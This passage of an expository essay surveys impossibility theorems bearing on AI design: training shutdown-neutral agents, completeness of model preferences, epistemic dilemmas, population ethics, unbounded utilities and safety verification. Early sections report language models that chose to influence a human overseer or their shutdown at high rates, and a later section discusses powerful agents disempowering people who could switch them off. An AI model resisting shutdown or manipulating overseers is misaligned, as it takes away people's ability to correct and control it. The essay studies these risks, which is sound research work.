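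Under two standard training methods, agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. The new agents scored 0.74 on usefulness with both methods, while ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the new agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The usefulness score doesn't count coins that an agent misses by choosing a short life, so it leaves out the loss that worries Thorstad.

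They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of such games. On 1,000 new descriptions, it picked the best long option 436 times and the best short option the other 564 times.

The more important test offered the model a chance to influence a human overseer, though doing so would lower its reward for a given length of life. Across 100 prompts, an ordinary version took the chance 91% of the time and the POST version 47%. The drop is large, but Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent would never accept that reduction in reward. A coin toss between the two options would give about 50%, so the POST version may have learned to choose at random without learning when it shouldn't.

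Later results are somewhat better. A post on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to its abstract, training roughly halved the average probability that a model would give something up to influence shutdown. Qwen started at 0.62 and ended at 0.30, while Llama went from 0.42 down to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none. An agent that tries to influence its shutdown at these rates is still far from safe.

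### How complete language models' preferences are

If ordinary training already pushes models towards complete preferences, POST training has to work against it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more decisively, and their choices fitted the utilities better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

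The low rate of cycles is good evidence of transitivity, at least for questions in this format. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the models had to name one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always named the first option would come out as indifferent. The fitted utilities rank every pair, even where a model has a gap. Answers can also depend on how questions are presented, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found for models' expressed cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

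A better test of completeness would look for the pattern in the ice cream example. If a model splits its choices evenly between X and Y, the tester improves Y a little and asks again. A model that valued them equally should now choose Y, while one with a gap should keep splitting its choices.

Cullen and colleagues' multiple-choice games come close to this test. The coin in the long life was worth between 1 and 25 more than the coin in the short life. If the trained model had complete preferences, this difference should usually have determined its choice, as it always did for the ordinary model. Instead, the trained model's average neutrality was 0.97, which corresponds to a split of about 60 to 40. So training can produce a gap that persists despite improvements of this size, though so far only in short descriptions of a game with two coins.

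## Keeping every requirement and accepting violations

Designers who only want a machine that accepts shutdown can give up completeness without first deciding whether rationality requires it. Someone who thinks that every requirement on a list is correct can't give one up so easily. They may prefer to keep them all and accept that even the best possible reasoner will violate at least one.

### Doubting a correct proof

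The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, reaches this view through an example. You prove a theorem of logic, T, after having coffee with your friend Jocko, and you check the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells you that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who drink it, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms. Your palms are sweaty. In fact you are one of the 1% who are immune, and your proof is correct. Three requirements bear on how confident you should be of T:

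1. Evidence: your beliefs about matters of fact should fit your evidence. You should therefore think it very likely that the drug has impaired your reasoning.
2. Integration: your confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable you think the reasoning behind it was. You should therefore be less than certain of T.
3. Coherence: T is a logical truth, so you should give it probability 1.

You can't meet all three. More computing power wouldn't help, because you already have a correct proof.

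Christensen argues that you can't dismiss the worry by pointing out that your proof of T also proves you haven't come to believe a falsehood. If that were a good reason to ignore a slight doubt, it would be an equally good reason to ignore the drug, and ignoring the drug seems plainly irrational. Your immunity doesn't help either, because you have no evidence of it and people who aren't immune feel just as sure of their proofs.

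The conflict would matter less if only flawed reasoners faced it. Christensen therefore considers an agent who never makes a mistake in reasoning but has limited information about the world. She needs evidence to believe that she never errs, because this is a fact about her. Her perfect record doesn't rule out a mistake today, and she could feel clear-headed despite an impairment that nobody can feel. So she should doubt herself at least slightly, and by Integration she should be slightly less than certain of T.

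Perhaps she could doubt her ability in general and still be certain of each theorem. But if she has only moderate confidence in her ability and becomes certain of 10,000 theorems in a row, she would have to conclude that she got every one right, probably by extraordinary luck. She couldn't treat the run of successes as evidence of her skill, just as a driver can't test a fuel gauge by checking it against its own reading.

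Christensen calls the result Murphy's Law for epistemology: if something may have gone wrong in your thinking about T, then something has. Either you are certain of T and ignore that you may be mistaken, or you are uncertain and violate coherence. An all-knowing agent might avoid this dilemma, but it would not show how to reason with incomplete information. An agent that never considered its own reliability would avoid it only by ignoring relevant possibilities.

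Christensen keeps all three requirements because a conflict between ideals doesn't normally discredit them. Scientists want theories that are simple and that fit the data, and they still value simplicity when the two aims conflict. Logic also seems to matter in its own right. Suppose Cherry reasons flawlessly to a conclusion and Kelly reaches the same one through faulty reasoning, and they have equal confidence in it and equal reason to doubt themselves. Cherry's belief still seems more rational. Christensen concludes that greater coherence is better when other things are equal, which is sometimes not the case.

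Bayes' theorem can't balance the three. A coherent reasoner gives T probability 1 whatever it learns, so news about the drug doesn't change that probability. Similarly, a logical inductor treats everything on its theorem prover's list as settled, so it can't learn that the prover is faulty.

### Whether rationality can demand the impossible

Some philosophers remove the conflict by assigning the requirements to different standards. The claim that 23 × 17 is 391 is true in every possible world, so on the usual Bayesian account no evidence can count against it. Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, suggests that ideal agents who know they are ideal can ignore reports of their own mistakes, while everyone else should allow for such reports. Declan Smithies adds in a comment on the post that "should" has more than one meaning. You should stay certain by ideal standards,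 but often not by the standards that suit limited agents.

Christensen argues in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (2020) that dividing the norms into two kinds has drawbacks. One is that you can have only one degree of confidence in T at a time, and two standards that give different answers don't settle what it should be.

The best-known objection to conflicting requirements is that "ought" implies "can". Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, distinguishes two forms of this principle. A baseball fan whose wishful thinking leaves them psychologically unable to stop believing that the Red Sox will win may still be irrational to believe it. A better-functioning mind would meet the requirement the fan violates, whereas the coffee drinker fails however well their mind works. Requirements that nobody could meet even in principle are much harder to accept.

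However, you can meet each requirement on its own. You can be certain of T, and you can doubt it. The demand becomes impossible only if we add the principle of agglomeration: if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. Skipper thinks this principle is hard to give up. Hughes rejects it in *Dilemmic Epistemology* (2017). Suppose you promise Jack that you will meet him but not Jill, and promise Jill that you will meet her but not Jack. You plausibly have two obligations, but it makes little sense to say you have a single obligation to do something inconceivable.

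The usual argument for "ought implies can" concerns single actions. You have no duty to end all suffering by snapping your fingers, and the obvious explanation is that you can't. Hughes points out that this doesn't show that you must be able to fulfil all your duties together. The case of a medic with a hundred dying patients and one dose of the cure might seem to show this, since the medic surely isn't obliged to cure each of them. Hughes replies that this intuition depends on the large number of patients. Many people do see a dilemma when there are only two, and conflicts about belief likewise involve only a few demands. Hughes also distinguishes violating a requirement from deserving blame, because someone with a good excuse has still done something that needs excusing.

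In Hughes's main example, a thief replaces your favorite mug with a perfect copy. You ought to believe only truths, and you ought to be rational, but the rational belief, that the mug in your dishwasher is yours, is false. This conflict is less troubling than the drugged coffee case, because one can treat truth as the aim of belief and rationality as the only requirement. Christensen's three requirements are each harder to set aside, because they all concern how well someone thinks with the information they have.

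Another objection, from Daniel Greco, is that a real dilemma should have a lasting effect whatever a person does, such as the guilt that follows a moral dilemma. For beliefs, the effect would be that others stop trusting the person's judgement. Suppose you know that Dylan will face a dilemma tomorrow. You then rely on her judgement today while knowing that you won't tomorrow, whatever she concludes. This conflicts with the principle that a rational person's present beliefs should already reflect what they expect to believe later. Hughes (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, replies that you can stop relying on her today. If you couldn't, the same argument would apply to any mistake you could foresee, and would show that there are no norms of belief.

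### From a billion people to a trillion

Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, has its own impossibility theorems. Derek Parfit discovered the first of these conflicts, known as the mere addition paradox. Let welfare measure how good a person's life is, with anything above zero worth living, and consider three requirements:

- Addition: adding people whose lives are worth living, without making anyone else worse off, doesn't make a population worse.
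- Equality: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and has higher total welfare than the other, which is unequal, the equal one is better.
- Quality: a billion people at welfare 100 are at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living.

Start with a billion people at 100. Add as many people again at a tenth of their welfare, then compare the result with an equal population of the same size and slightly higher total welfare, and repeat:

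| Population | Total welfare (billions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 billion at 100 and 1 billion at 10 | 110 | 55 |
| 2 billion at 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 billion at 60 and 2 billion at 6 | 132 | 33 |
| 4 billion at 36 | 144 | 36 |
| After ten rounds: 1,024 billion at 0.6 | 619 | 0.6 |

Addition implies that the second population is no worse than the first, and Equality implies that the third is better than the second. The same two steps justify every later round. If "better" is transitive, a population of about a trillion people with lives barely worth living is better than a population of a billion with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and Quality rules it out.

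Any two of the three requirements can be satisfied together. Ranking populations by total welfare violates only Quality, and ranking them by average welfare violates only Addition. Judging a population by its happiest member is absurd, but it violates only Equality. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved related theorems from conditions that are harder to reject. In one, the condition on adding people applies only if everyone who already exists also becomes better off.

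### Uncertainty about which requirement is right

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) concludes from such theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate doctors' time or control weapons, should not have a utility function in the strict sense. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it has to violate one of the requirements.

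Learning the function from people doesn't avoid this. A supervisor may approve every step in the table and still reject the final result, and any complete ranking learned from these answers must contradict some of them. Compromise formulas fail too. Suppose a score gives 99% of the weight to average welfare and 1% to total welfare in billions. The first population scores 100. After 26 rounds the average is close to zero, but the total has grown so much that the score is about 114, so the formula ranks the final population above the first. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to choose which requirement to violate when people disagree so much about it.

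Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective instead, and proves how much uncertainty the theorems require. A shorter version of the example shows both results. The small population is the original billion people at 100. Adding 999 billion people at 0.5 gives the mixed population, whose total welfare is 599.5 billion. The vast population is a trillion people at 0.6, which totals 600 billion. Addition implies that mixed is at least as good as small, Equality implies that vast is better than mixed, and Quality implies that small is at least as good as vast.

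One form of uncertainty lets the system leave some comparisons open, like an agent with incomplete preferences. It must leave at least two open. If it accepts both Addition and Equality, for example, transitivity implies that the vast population is better than the small one, which settles the third comparison. A system could rank the vast population above the mixed one and leave the small population unranked against both. Eckersley cites John Broome's view that it is vague how good a life must be before adding it improves the world as a theory of roughly this kind.

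The other form gives probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three requirements, so their probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a third or more. With a cycle of n comparisons, the bound is 1/n. A system can meet the bound exactly by giving a probability of one third to each of these rankings, from best to worst:

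- vast, mixed, small (violates Quality)
- small, vast, mixed (violates Addition)
- mixed, small, vast (violates Equality)

Here each requirement is probably correct, but the system is certain that at least one is mistaken. Christensen, by contrast, holds that all the conflicting requirements are correct.

Eckersley hopes that such uncertainty will also make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that nearly all powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. But this exception may cover the most important case, because people who can switch a system off threaten almost anything it might want to achieve. Control over resources is also useful whether the small, mixed or vast population is best.

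### What the agent does

An agent still has to act, however many requirements it respects, and Skipper uses this against Christensen. Nearly everyone agrees that the coffee drinker should become less confident of T, so in this case coherence gives way. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* counts a conflict as a dilemma only if neither norm outweighs or cancels the other, so by its definition this case isn't a dilemma. Skipper argues that if Christensen adds that coherence should give way, his view becomes little more than a "notational variant" of the view that ideal rationality doesn't require certainty about logic.

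Comparing Cherry and Kelly doesn't settle the matter. Skipper suggests that logic may govern the steps of reasoning rather than how confident a person ends up, which would also explain why Cherry is more rational. That leaves open whether a person who rightly doubts T has fallen short of an ideal, but it is hard to find a decision that depends on the answer. Conflicting requirements can still affect earlier decisions. Hughes notes that people who want to meet all their requirements have a reason to seek reliable sources, since misleading evidence creates the conflicts.

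Eckersley's proposal changes behavior, but not always for the better. Under one rule in the paper, the agent takes the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asks people. With the three rankings above, mixed is better than small, vast is better than mixed, and small is better than vast, each with probability two thirds. This is the same cycle as in majority voting among Ana, Bob and Carla. If the required margin is 20 percentage points and the options come up in pairs, the agent will move from small to mixed to vast and back to small, and may pay for each move. If all three come up together, each has a one in three chance of being best, so the agent asks for help.

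A margin above 33 points would make it ask every time, but the theorem applies equally to the people it asks. The agent could also pick a ranking at random. If it picks once and keeps to the result, it has a utility function and has in effect dropped a requirement. If it picks afresh for each decision, it favors no requirement systematically, which Eckersley counts as an advantage, but it may undo something expensive it did the day before. For comparisons left open, Eckersley suggests options that include doing nothing, searching for a better option and doing more research, but admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, since it leaves the population as it is.

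An agent that decides case by case which requirements to violate can fail to respect them all as far as possible. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) show why in *Axiomatic Choice*. They describe a decision by the situation, the rule the agent uses and the outcome, and a requirement can concern any of these. Suppose a family goes to the beach or the museum every Saturday, and is required to go to the beach on sunny days by following the rule "always the beach", and to the museum on wet days by following the rule "always the museum". This requirement settles where to go in any weather. But a family that goes to those places is following a third rule, "beach if sunny, museum if wet", and so never obeys the requirement. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the decision-evaluation paradox.

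The requirement looks contrived, but one like it arises naturally from trying to please several people. Suppose Alice wants each trip to suit the weather, Bob wants the family to follow the rule "always the beach", and Carla wants it to follow the rule "always the museum". If the family goes to the beach on sunny days and the museum on wet days, it satisfies only Alice, because it follows neither rule. It seems to satisfy Bob as well on sunny days and Carla as well on wet days, because each trip matches one of their rules. Going to the beach every week would satisfy Bob all the time, and Alice too whenever it was sunny.

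The paradox can't arise if a requirement concerns only which outcome follows which situation, or only which rule the agent uses. It arises from mixing the two kinds, or from switching between rules. Many of the requirements in impossibility theorems concern rules. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, for example, compares what a voting rule does with different sets of rankings. Likewise, a group that uses Borda counting only when there is no Condorcet winner is not following the Borda rule, even when it chooses the Borda winner. An agent that wants to violate as few requirements as possible therefore has to compare whole policies, including what it would do under each one in situations that may never arise.

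## Deciding which requirement to give up

Counting violations makes sense only if all the requirements matter equally, and they rarely do. Giving up one rather than another therefore needs a different justification.

### Grounds for a choice

An obvious first step is to examine the case for each requirement separately. Sometimes the examples that make a requirement compelling support a weaker version equally well, as the success of science does for the Gaifman condition.

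The argument for a requirement may also assume abilities that the agent lacks. For example, the Dutch book argument for coherence with arithmetic is a poor reason to demand coherence from a program with limited time to answer, because the program would be safe from Dutch books only if it knew all of mathematics.

Some violations also do more harm than others. A logical inductor that doubts a true law still learns to predict the law's instances, but a Bayesian whose probabilities swing back and forth forever has no stable probabilities to plan with. A violation that makes an agent exploitable is dangerous only if somebody can offer the agent the bets.

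Changing the assumptions slightly can show how much the conflict depends on them. The grain of truth problem went away once players could use an oracle that sometimes answers at random, so it depended heavily on which strategies the model allowed. Arrow's conflict depends less on its exact assumptions, since similar theorems hold for rules that only pick a winner.

People also list requirements for different purposes. "Capable agents will have complete preferences" is a prediction, while "this machine should have complete preferences" is a design decision. Evidence for the prediction may suggest that a shutdownable agent is harder to build, but not that it is less desirable.

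These considerations can favor giving up different requirements. Unbounded utilities are a good test of them because every requirement in the conflict looks reasonable, and people who have studied it closely still disagree about which one to drop.

### The St Petersburg lottery

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You win $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 for heads on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possible result adds a dollar to the expected winnings, because ½ × $2 = $1, ¼ × $4 = $1, and so on forever. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, and someone who maximizes them should pay any price to play. Yet according to an older version of the entry, many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game". At that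 price you make a profit only if the first four tosses all land tails, which happens one time in sixteen.

Daniel Bernoulli, who published the puzzle in 1738, answered that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. If the utility of money grows as its logarithm, the lottery is worth only $4 to someone with no other wealth. But the problem returns if each prize is the square of the last ($4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on), because the logarithms of the prizes then double at every step, as the dollars did in the original lottery. Suitable prizes create the same problem for any agent with unbounded utilities, meaning that however good an outcome is, some other outcome is at least twice as good.

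No casino can offer the lottery. A casino with 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, could pay in full only if heads came up within thirty tosses, so the expected winnings would be $31.

An agent may face such a lottery even if nobody offers it a gamble. Suppose it cares about the number of happy people who will ever live, and gives small probabilities to enormous future populations. If the probabilities shrink more slowly than the populations grow, the expected number of people is infinite whatever the agent does. Paul Christiano became unhappy with unbounded utilities for this kind of reason, after he tried to estimate things like the value of faster technological progress and found no way to get coherent answers.

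### Christiano's theorems

In 2022 Christiano proved that the trouble doesn't come from the formula for expected utility. The simplest theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which may have infinitely many possible outcomes. The preferences needn't be complete or transitive, but they should meet three conditions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless series of prizes. The agent prefers a coin toss for the first prize, with the baseline as the alternative, to the baseline for certain. It also prefers a coin toss for each later prize to the previous prize for certain.
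- Dominance: suppose two lotteries each pick from an endless list of smaller lotteries, using the same probabilities. If the agent prefers every item on the second list to the matching item on the first, it prefers the second lottery.

Take someone who values every extra year of life equally, and let the prizes be 1, 3, 9, 27 years and so on. A coin toss for 3 years beats 1 year for certain, because it is worth 1.5 years on average. Now take the lottery in the first two columns and replace each result with something better:

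| Probability | Original result | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | coin toss for 1 year |
| 1/4 | 1 year | coin toss for 3 years |
| 1/8 | 3 years | coin toss for 9 years |
| 1/16 | 9 years | coin toss for 27 years |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, this person prefers the new lottery. But the new lottery gives 1 year with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, 3 years with probability ⅛, 9 years with probability 1/16 and so on, and nothing with probability ½. These are the original probabilities, so the person prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

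Any two of the conditions can hold together. An agent that maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility violates only the condition on utilities. One that maximizes the expectation of an unbounded utility, but has no preference when an expectation is infinite or undefined, violates only dominance. An agent that prefers everything to everything, which nobody wants to build, violates only antisymmetry.

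The conflict gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider a lottery over good years and years of suffering:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | +1 | −3 | +9 | −27 | +81 | … |

We can group the results in pairs from the left, with the first result in each pair twice as likely as the second. The pair of +1 and −3 averages −1/3, the pair of +9 and −27 averages −3, and every later pair is also negative, so the lottery consists entirely of parts that are worse than nothing. If we instead set +1 aside and start pairing from −3, the pair of −3 and +9 averages +1, the pair of −27 and +81 averages +9, and every part is better than nothing.

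This proof requires much less than full dominance. It requires only that a lottery is better than a fixed outcome if all its parts are better, and worse if all its parts are worse. An agent that rejects this condition may turn down a lottery even though it would accept every part of it.

Christiano gives another version in which the results are +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. Each pair is worth nothing, so the whole lottery seems to be worth nothing. But if we set +1 aside, the remaining results also form pairs worth nothing. The lottery is then a coin toss between +1 and something worth nothing, which is better than nothing. The assumptions are that preferences are transitive, that a coin toss between a better and a worse thing falls between them in value, and that a mixture of things of equal value has that same value.

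A later version of the simplest theorem avoids adding up infinitely many strict preferences, which one might suspect of causing the trouble. Its dominance condition says only that if every part of one lottery is at least as good as the matching part of another, the whole is at least as good too. It also assumes transitivity, and that getting something good for certain is better than getting it with any lower probability and the baseline otherwise. The argument starts with a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/3, 1 year with probability 2/9, 3 years with probability 4/27, and each later prize with two thirds the probability of the one before.

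1. Take away the one-year prize. The lottery is no better than it was, and it now gives nothing with probability 5/9.
2. Match each remaining prize with an equal chance of nothing, so that each becomes a coin toss. The lottery now offers a toss for 3 years with probability 8/27, a toss for 9 years with probability 16/81, and so on. A 1/9 chance of nothing is left over.
3. Replace each coin toss with the previous prize for certain, which is no better.

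The final lottery gives 1 year with probability 8/27, 3 years with probability 16/81, and so on. The original lottery must be at least as good. But every prize is a third more likely in the final lottery than in the original, so the original amounts to a ¾ chance of playing the final one and should therefore be worse.

### Bounding the utilities

Most people who discuss these theorems think unbounded utilities are the easiest requirement to give up. A bounded utility function can rank all guaranteed outcomes exactly as an unbounded one does, so the agent has to change only its attitude to risk and can still think that a longer life is always better.

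That change can be hard to accept. Suppose a life of *n* years has utility *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Someone with this utility function who expects to live a million years would turn down a billion years if getting them carried a 0.2% risk of immediate death. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, quote a similar complaint from the philosopher Vann McGee, that if utilities are bounded, there must be some date so distant that you would give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a candy bar today.

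They also discuss Methuselah, who says he would rather have any nonzero chance of extra life than a dollar, provided the number of extra years is large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they are unbounded. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a related objection, that a utility function is "not up for grabs", so if people love life without limit, a theorem can't show that they want something else. That is true, but the theorem does show that nobody's preferences over all lotteries meet every condition, so anyone who claims that theirs do must be wrong about at least one.

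Dominance requires something slightly weaker than a bound on utility. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom any increase in the chance of visiting the aquarium outweighs any change in the chance of visiting the park. Ordinary numerical utilities can't represent her preferences, but she can satisfy dominance by comparing the chances of the aquarium first and using the park only to break ties. Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy a full version of dominance exactly when a list of bounded utilities, compared in order of priority, can represent them. The list may be infinitely long, but it must have a first entry. Dominance therefore allows some goods to be infinitely better than others, but rules out an endless series in which each good is infinitely better than the one before.

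### Restricting the lotteries

Another reply keeps unbounded utilities but rules out the lotteries that cause trouble. If an agent gives extreme outcomes low enough probabilities, all its expectations are finite. They stay finite when two such sets of beliefs are mixed, or when the agent learns something that had a positive probability. The theorems then no longer apply, because the agent could never believe it faced the lottery in the proof.

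*utility need not be bounded* works out an axiomatic version. It starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which are used to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, and locates the flaw in their treatment of infinite games. Every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies the revised ones, as do some agents with unbounded utilities, and arguments based on the St Petersburg lottery no longer apply.

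This shows that the reply is consistent, but it does not explain why an agent's beliefs should keep expected utility finite. Solomonoff's prior, for example, makes it infinite for any unbounded utility function that a program can compute. A short program can toss coins to choose a number and then search for an outcome with at least that much utility. Some program of this kind describes a St Petersburg lottery, and Solomonoff's prior gives every such program a positive weight.

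An agent could adjust its prior by dividing each hypothesis's probability by how much is at stake under it. This "leverage penalty" has some appeal for the hypothesis that you personally hold the fate of a vast number of people, since few people can be in that position. Christiano objects that the penalty makes little sense for hypotheses about the size of the universe. If a universe could contain a vast number of people whose fate depends on you, it could also contain that many people making ordinary decisions about lunch.

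A stricter rule would allow each lottery only finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that unbounded utilities would mean much under this rule. They might still matter if you could face infinitely many different decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. But then your parents' choice of how to raise you would break the rule, because they were choosing among lotteries over everything you might decide, and these have infinitely many outcomes.

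### Giving up dominance

Some people accept infinite expectations and treat all infinitely good lotteries as equal or impossible to compare. But if every option has an infinite expectation, an agent that does this doesn't care about getting an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of every good outcome.

An agent could instead ignore tiny probabilities. That violates dominance even when the number of outcomes is finite. If it ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million, it will see no value in a lottery with two million equally likely outcomes, all of them wonderful.

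The best argument for dominance is what happens to agents who violate it. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money linearly and holds a St Petersburg ticket. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, because the lottery would be worth *n* dollars if it stopped after *n* tosses, and the full lottery is better than every such version. But the lottery always pays a finite sum, so she values the ticket more than anything it could pay.

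Someone in Long Beach offers Lin $100 to swap her ticket for another, based on a different coin. The ride costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid. If she can foresee such reversals, she will pay to avoid information. Suppose somebody is going to tell her what her own ticket paid, and then offer to exchange it for a fresh ticket if she pays $100. She knows that she would accept whatever she heard, but she now considers that exchange a bad deal, so she will pay $50 not to hear the news.

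Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This says that if you would prefer A to B whatever the answer to some question was, you should prefer A now, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Savage's version covers only questions with finitely many answers, which excludes even everyday questions such as what you might see when you look out of the window. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's version, such as avoiding sure losses and never paying to stay ignorant, support the infinite version equally well.

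Lin could avoid her losses by making a plan and sticking to it. One objection is that this amounts to ignoring decision theory in every decision but one. But updateless agents, geometrically rational couples and Thornley's shutdownable agents all protect themselves in the same way, and anyone who accepts that defense for them can hardly treat Lin's losses as decisive. Sticking to a plan doesn't help with the lottery of good and bad years, though, because that contradiction arises in a single comparison.

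Stochastic dominance is a more modest replacement. Under this condition, A is better than B if A gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. It avoids the contradictions above and still implies that taking the extra dollar is better. But Russell proved in 2023 that it conflicts with two moral requirements taken together. One is that people whom a choice doesn't affect shouldn't change which option is better. The other is that a big enough gain to people far away can always make up for a loss to people nearby. So replacing full dominance with stochastic dominance leaves anyone with an impartial concern for welfare facing a different conflict.

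### Giving up probability

At first, Christiano thought that people committed to unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, at least when making decisions. People could have preferences directly about the uncertain states of affairs they face, which are never bare lotteries. Christiano later became more sympathetic to violating dominance instead.

An independent argument supports part of this proposal. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* shows that an agent with unbounded utilities sometimes has to distinguish between gambles that give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Suppose Z is the payout of a St Petersburg ticket, and two other tickets depend on Z and a separate coin toss. Ticket X pays $2 on heads and twice Z on tails, while ticket Y pays twice Z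 on heads and $2 on tails. Both give each prize with the same probability as Z, but X and Y together always pay $2 more than two copies of Z. An agent that is indifferent between all three tickets will trade X and Y for two copies of Z, and lose $2 for certain.

So an agent might keep its probabilities but also care about which events bring which prizes. Such an agent escapes the simplest of Christiano's theorems, because it treats the lottery with the replacements as a different gamble from the original, even though the probabilities are the same. It doesn't escape the theorem about good and bad years, because both groupings there describe the same gamble. To escape that theorem, it would need a way to represent uncertainty other than probability, and nobody has proposed one that works as well in ordinary decisions.

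### What the grounds recommend

Dominance has strong support because the main arguments for the finite version still apply. Applying it doesn't require unusual abilities either, since Lin can see what she would do in infinitely many cases without checking them one by one. The conflict also remains under several weaker versions of dominance, though it disappears if there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Exploitation is a minor worry because no one can fund the bets. It is worse that an agent whose options all have infinite or undefined expectations has no guidance about ordinary choices.

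For a machine, these points favor bounded utilities. Its designers don't have to describe anyone's love of life correctly, and they have good reason to avoid a system that would stake everything on a minute chance of an enormous reward. They would have to choose the bound carefully, because a very high one would still allow reckless bets. The case is weaker for people deciding what they themselves value, because the preferences of McGee and Methuselah have independent support. Russell and Isaacs end by admitting, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think."

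### Specifications and barriers

The grounds above treat a theorem as a reason to choose between requirements. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) goes further and treats an impossibility result as a design specification if designers can calculate the limit from known features of the system, the theorem quantifies what is lost by crossing it, and there is a rule for what to do instead. For example, any method of sorting *n* items by comparing pairs needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. Programmers who need something faster therefore know to look for a method that doesn't compare pairs.

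Guo's main example is a limit on how many steps a language model can reason through reliably without help, which Guo estimates at between 19 and 31 steps for twelve open architectures, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. Guo proposes that a model should reason alone on tasks within the limit, check its work repeatedly on tasks up to twice the limit, and hand longer tasks to an external tool. The rule is useful if the limit is real, but the theorem depends on an assumption about the type of task, and the measurements come from models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

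Some results about combining preferences fit this pattern well. Gölz and colleagues quantify the loss with a bound on distortion that depends on how reliably people choose what they like better, and they identify a method that achieves the bound. Guo also counts Arrow's theorem as a precedent, but it doesn't quantify what is lost by dropping independence. Christiano's theorems don't quantify how bad it is to violate dominance, either. A specification also presupposes an agreed measure of performance, and people who disagree about whether an endlessly longer life is endlessly better disagree about that measure.

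*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) reads impossibility theorems as barriers. It counts a system as perfectly safe only if it causes no harm on any possible input, and argues that checking this is intractable. For any logical formula, one can build a system that does harm exactly when its input makes the formula false. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every input, and no known method checks this quickly for all formulas. Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI systems can do, accept a risk they can't rule out, or find a kind of safety that doesn't depend on checking behavior against a specification.

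The proof shows that checking an arbitrary system is hard, but engineers can choose to build systems that are easier to check. A rare system can also be easy to build, which weakens Yao's argument that safe systems are too rare to find. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 65,536 yes-or-no functions, and if only one is safe, a random choice will almost certainly miss it. The same is true of any exact specification. For example, only one of those functions reports whether an even number of the inputs are "yes", but a student can wire up a circuit for it in minutes. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, 0.372% had a hazard probability below the 1% threshold, so even blind search would succeed about once in 270 tries.

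Yao's best argument is that the worst case matters because a capable system with bad goals looks for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average behavior gives little assurance of safety. This is a sound reason to want guarantees for every input and to build systems that allow them, which is one of Yao's own options. But it doesn't show that such systems can't exist.

Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts theorems by the mechanism behind them (deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs or intractability), which suggests what kind of change might help. Faster computers or a narrower class of systems can ease intractability, but no amount of computing power would let a voting rule meet all of Arrow's requirements. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some theorems are too specific, or depend on hidden assumptions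 that limit where they apply.

Whether a theorem is a specification or a barrier often depends on which requirements a person is willing to give up. Yao's result about perfect safety is a barrier for someone who would accept no chance of failure, but someone who would accept a one in a billion chance can use it as a guide to what to build.

### Whether there is an ideal to describe

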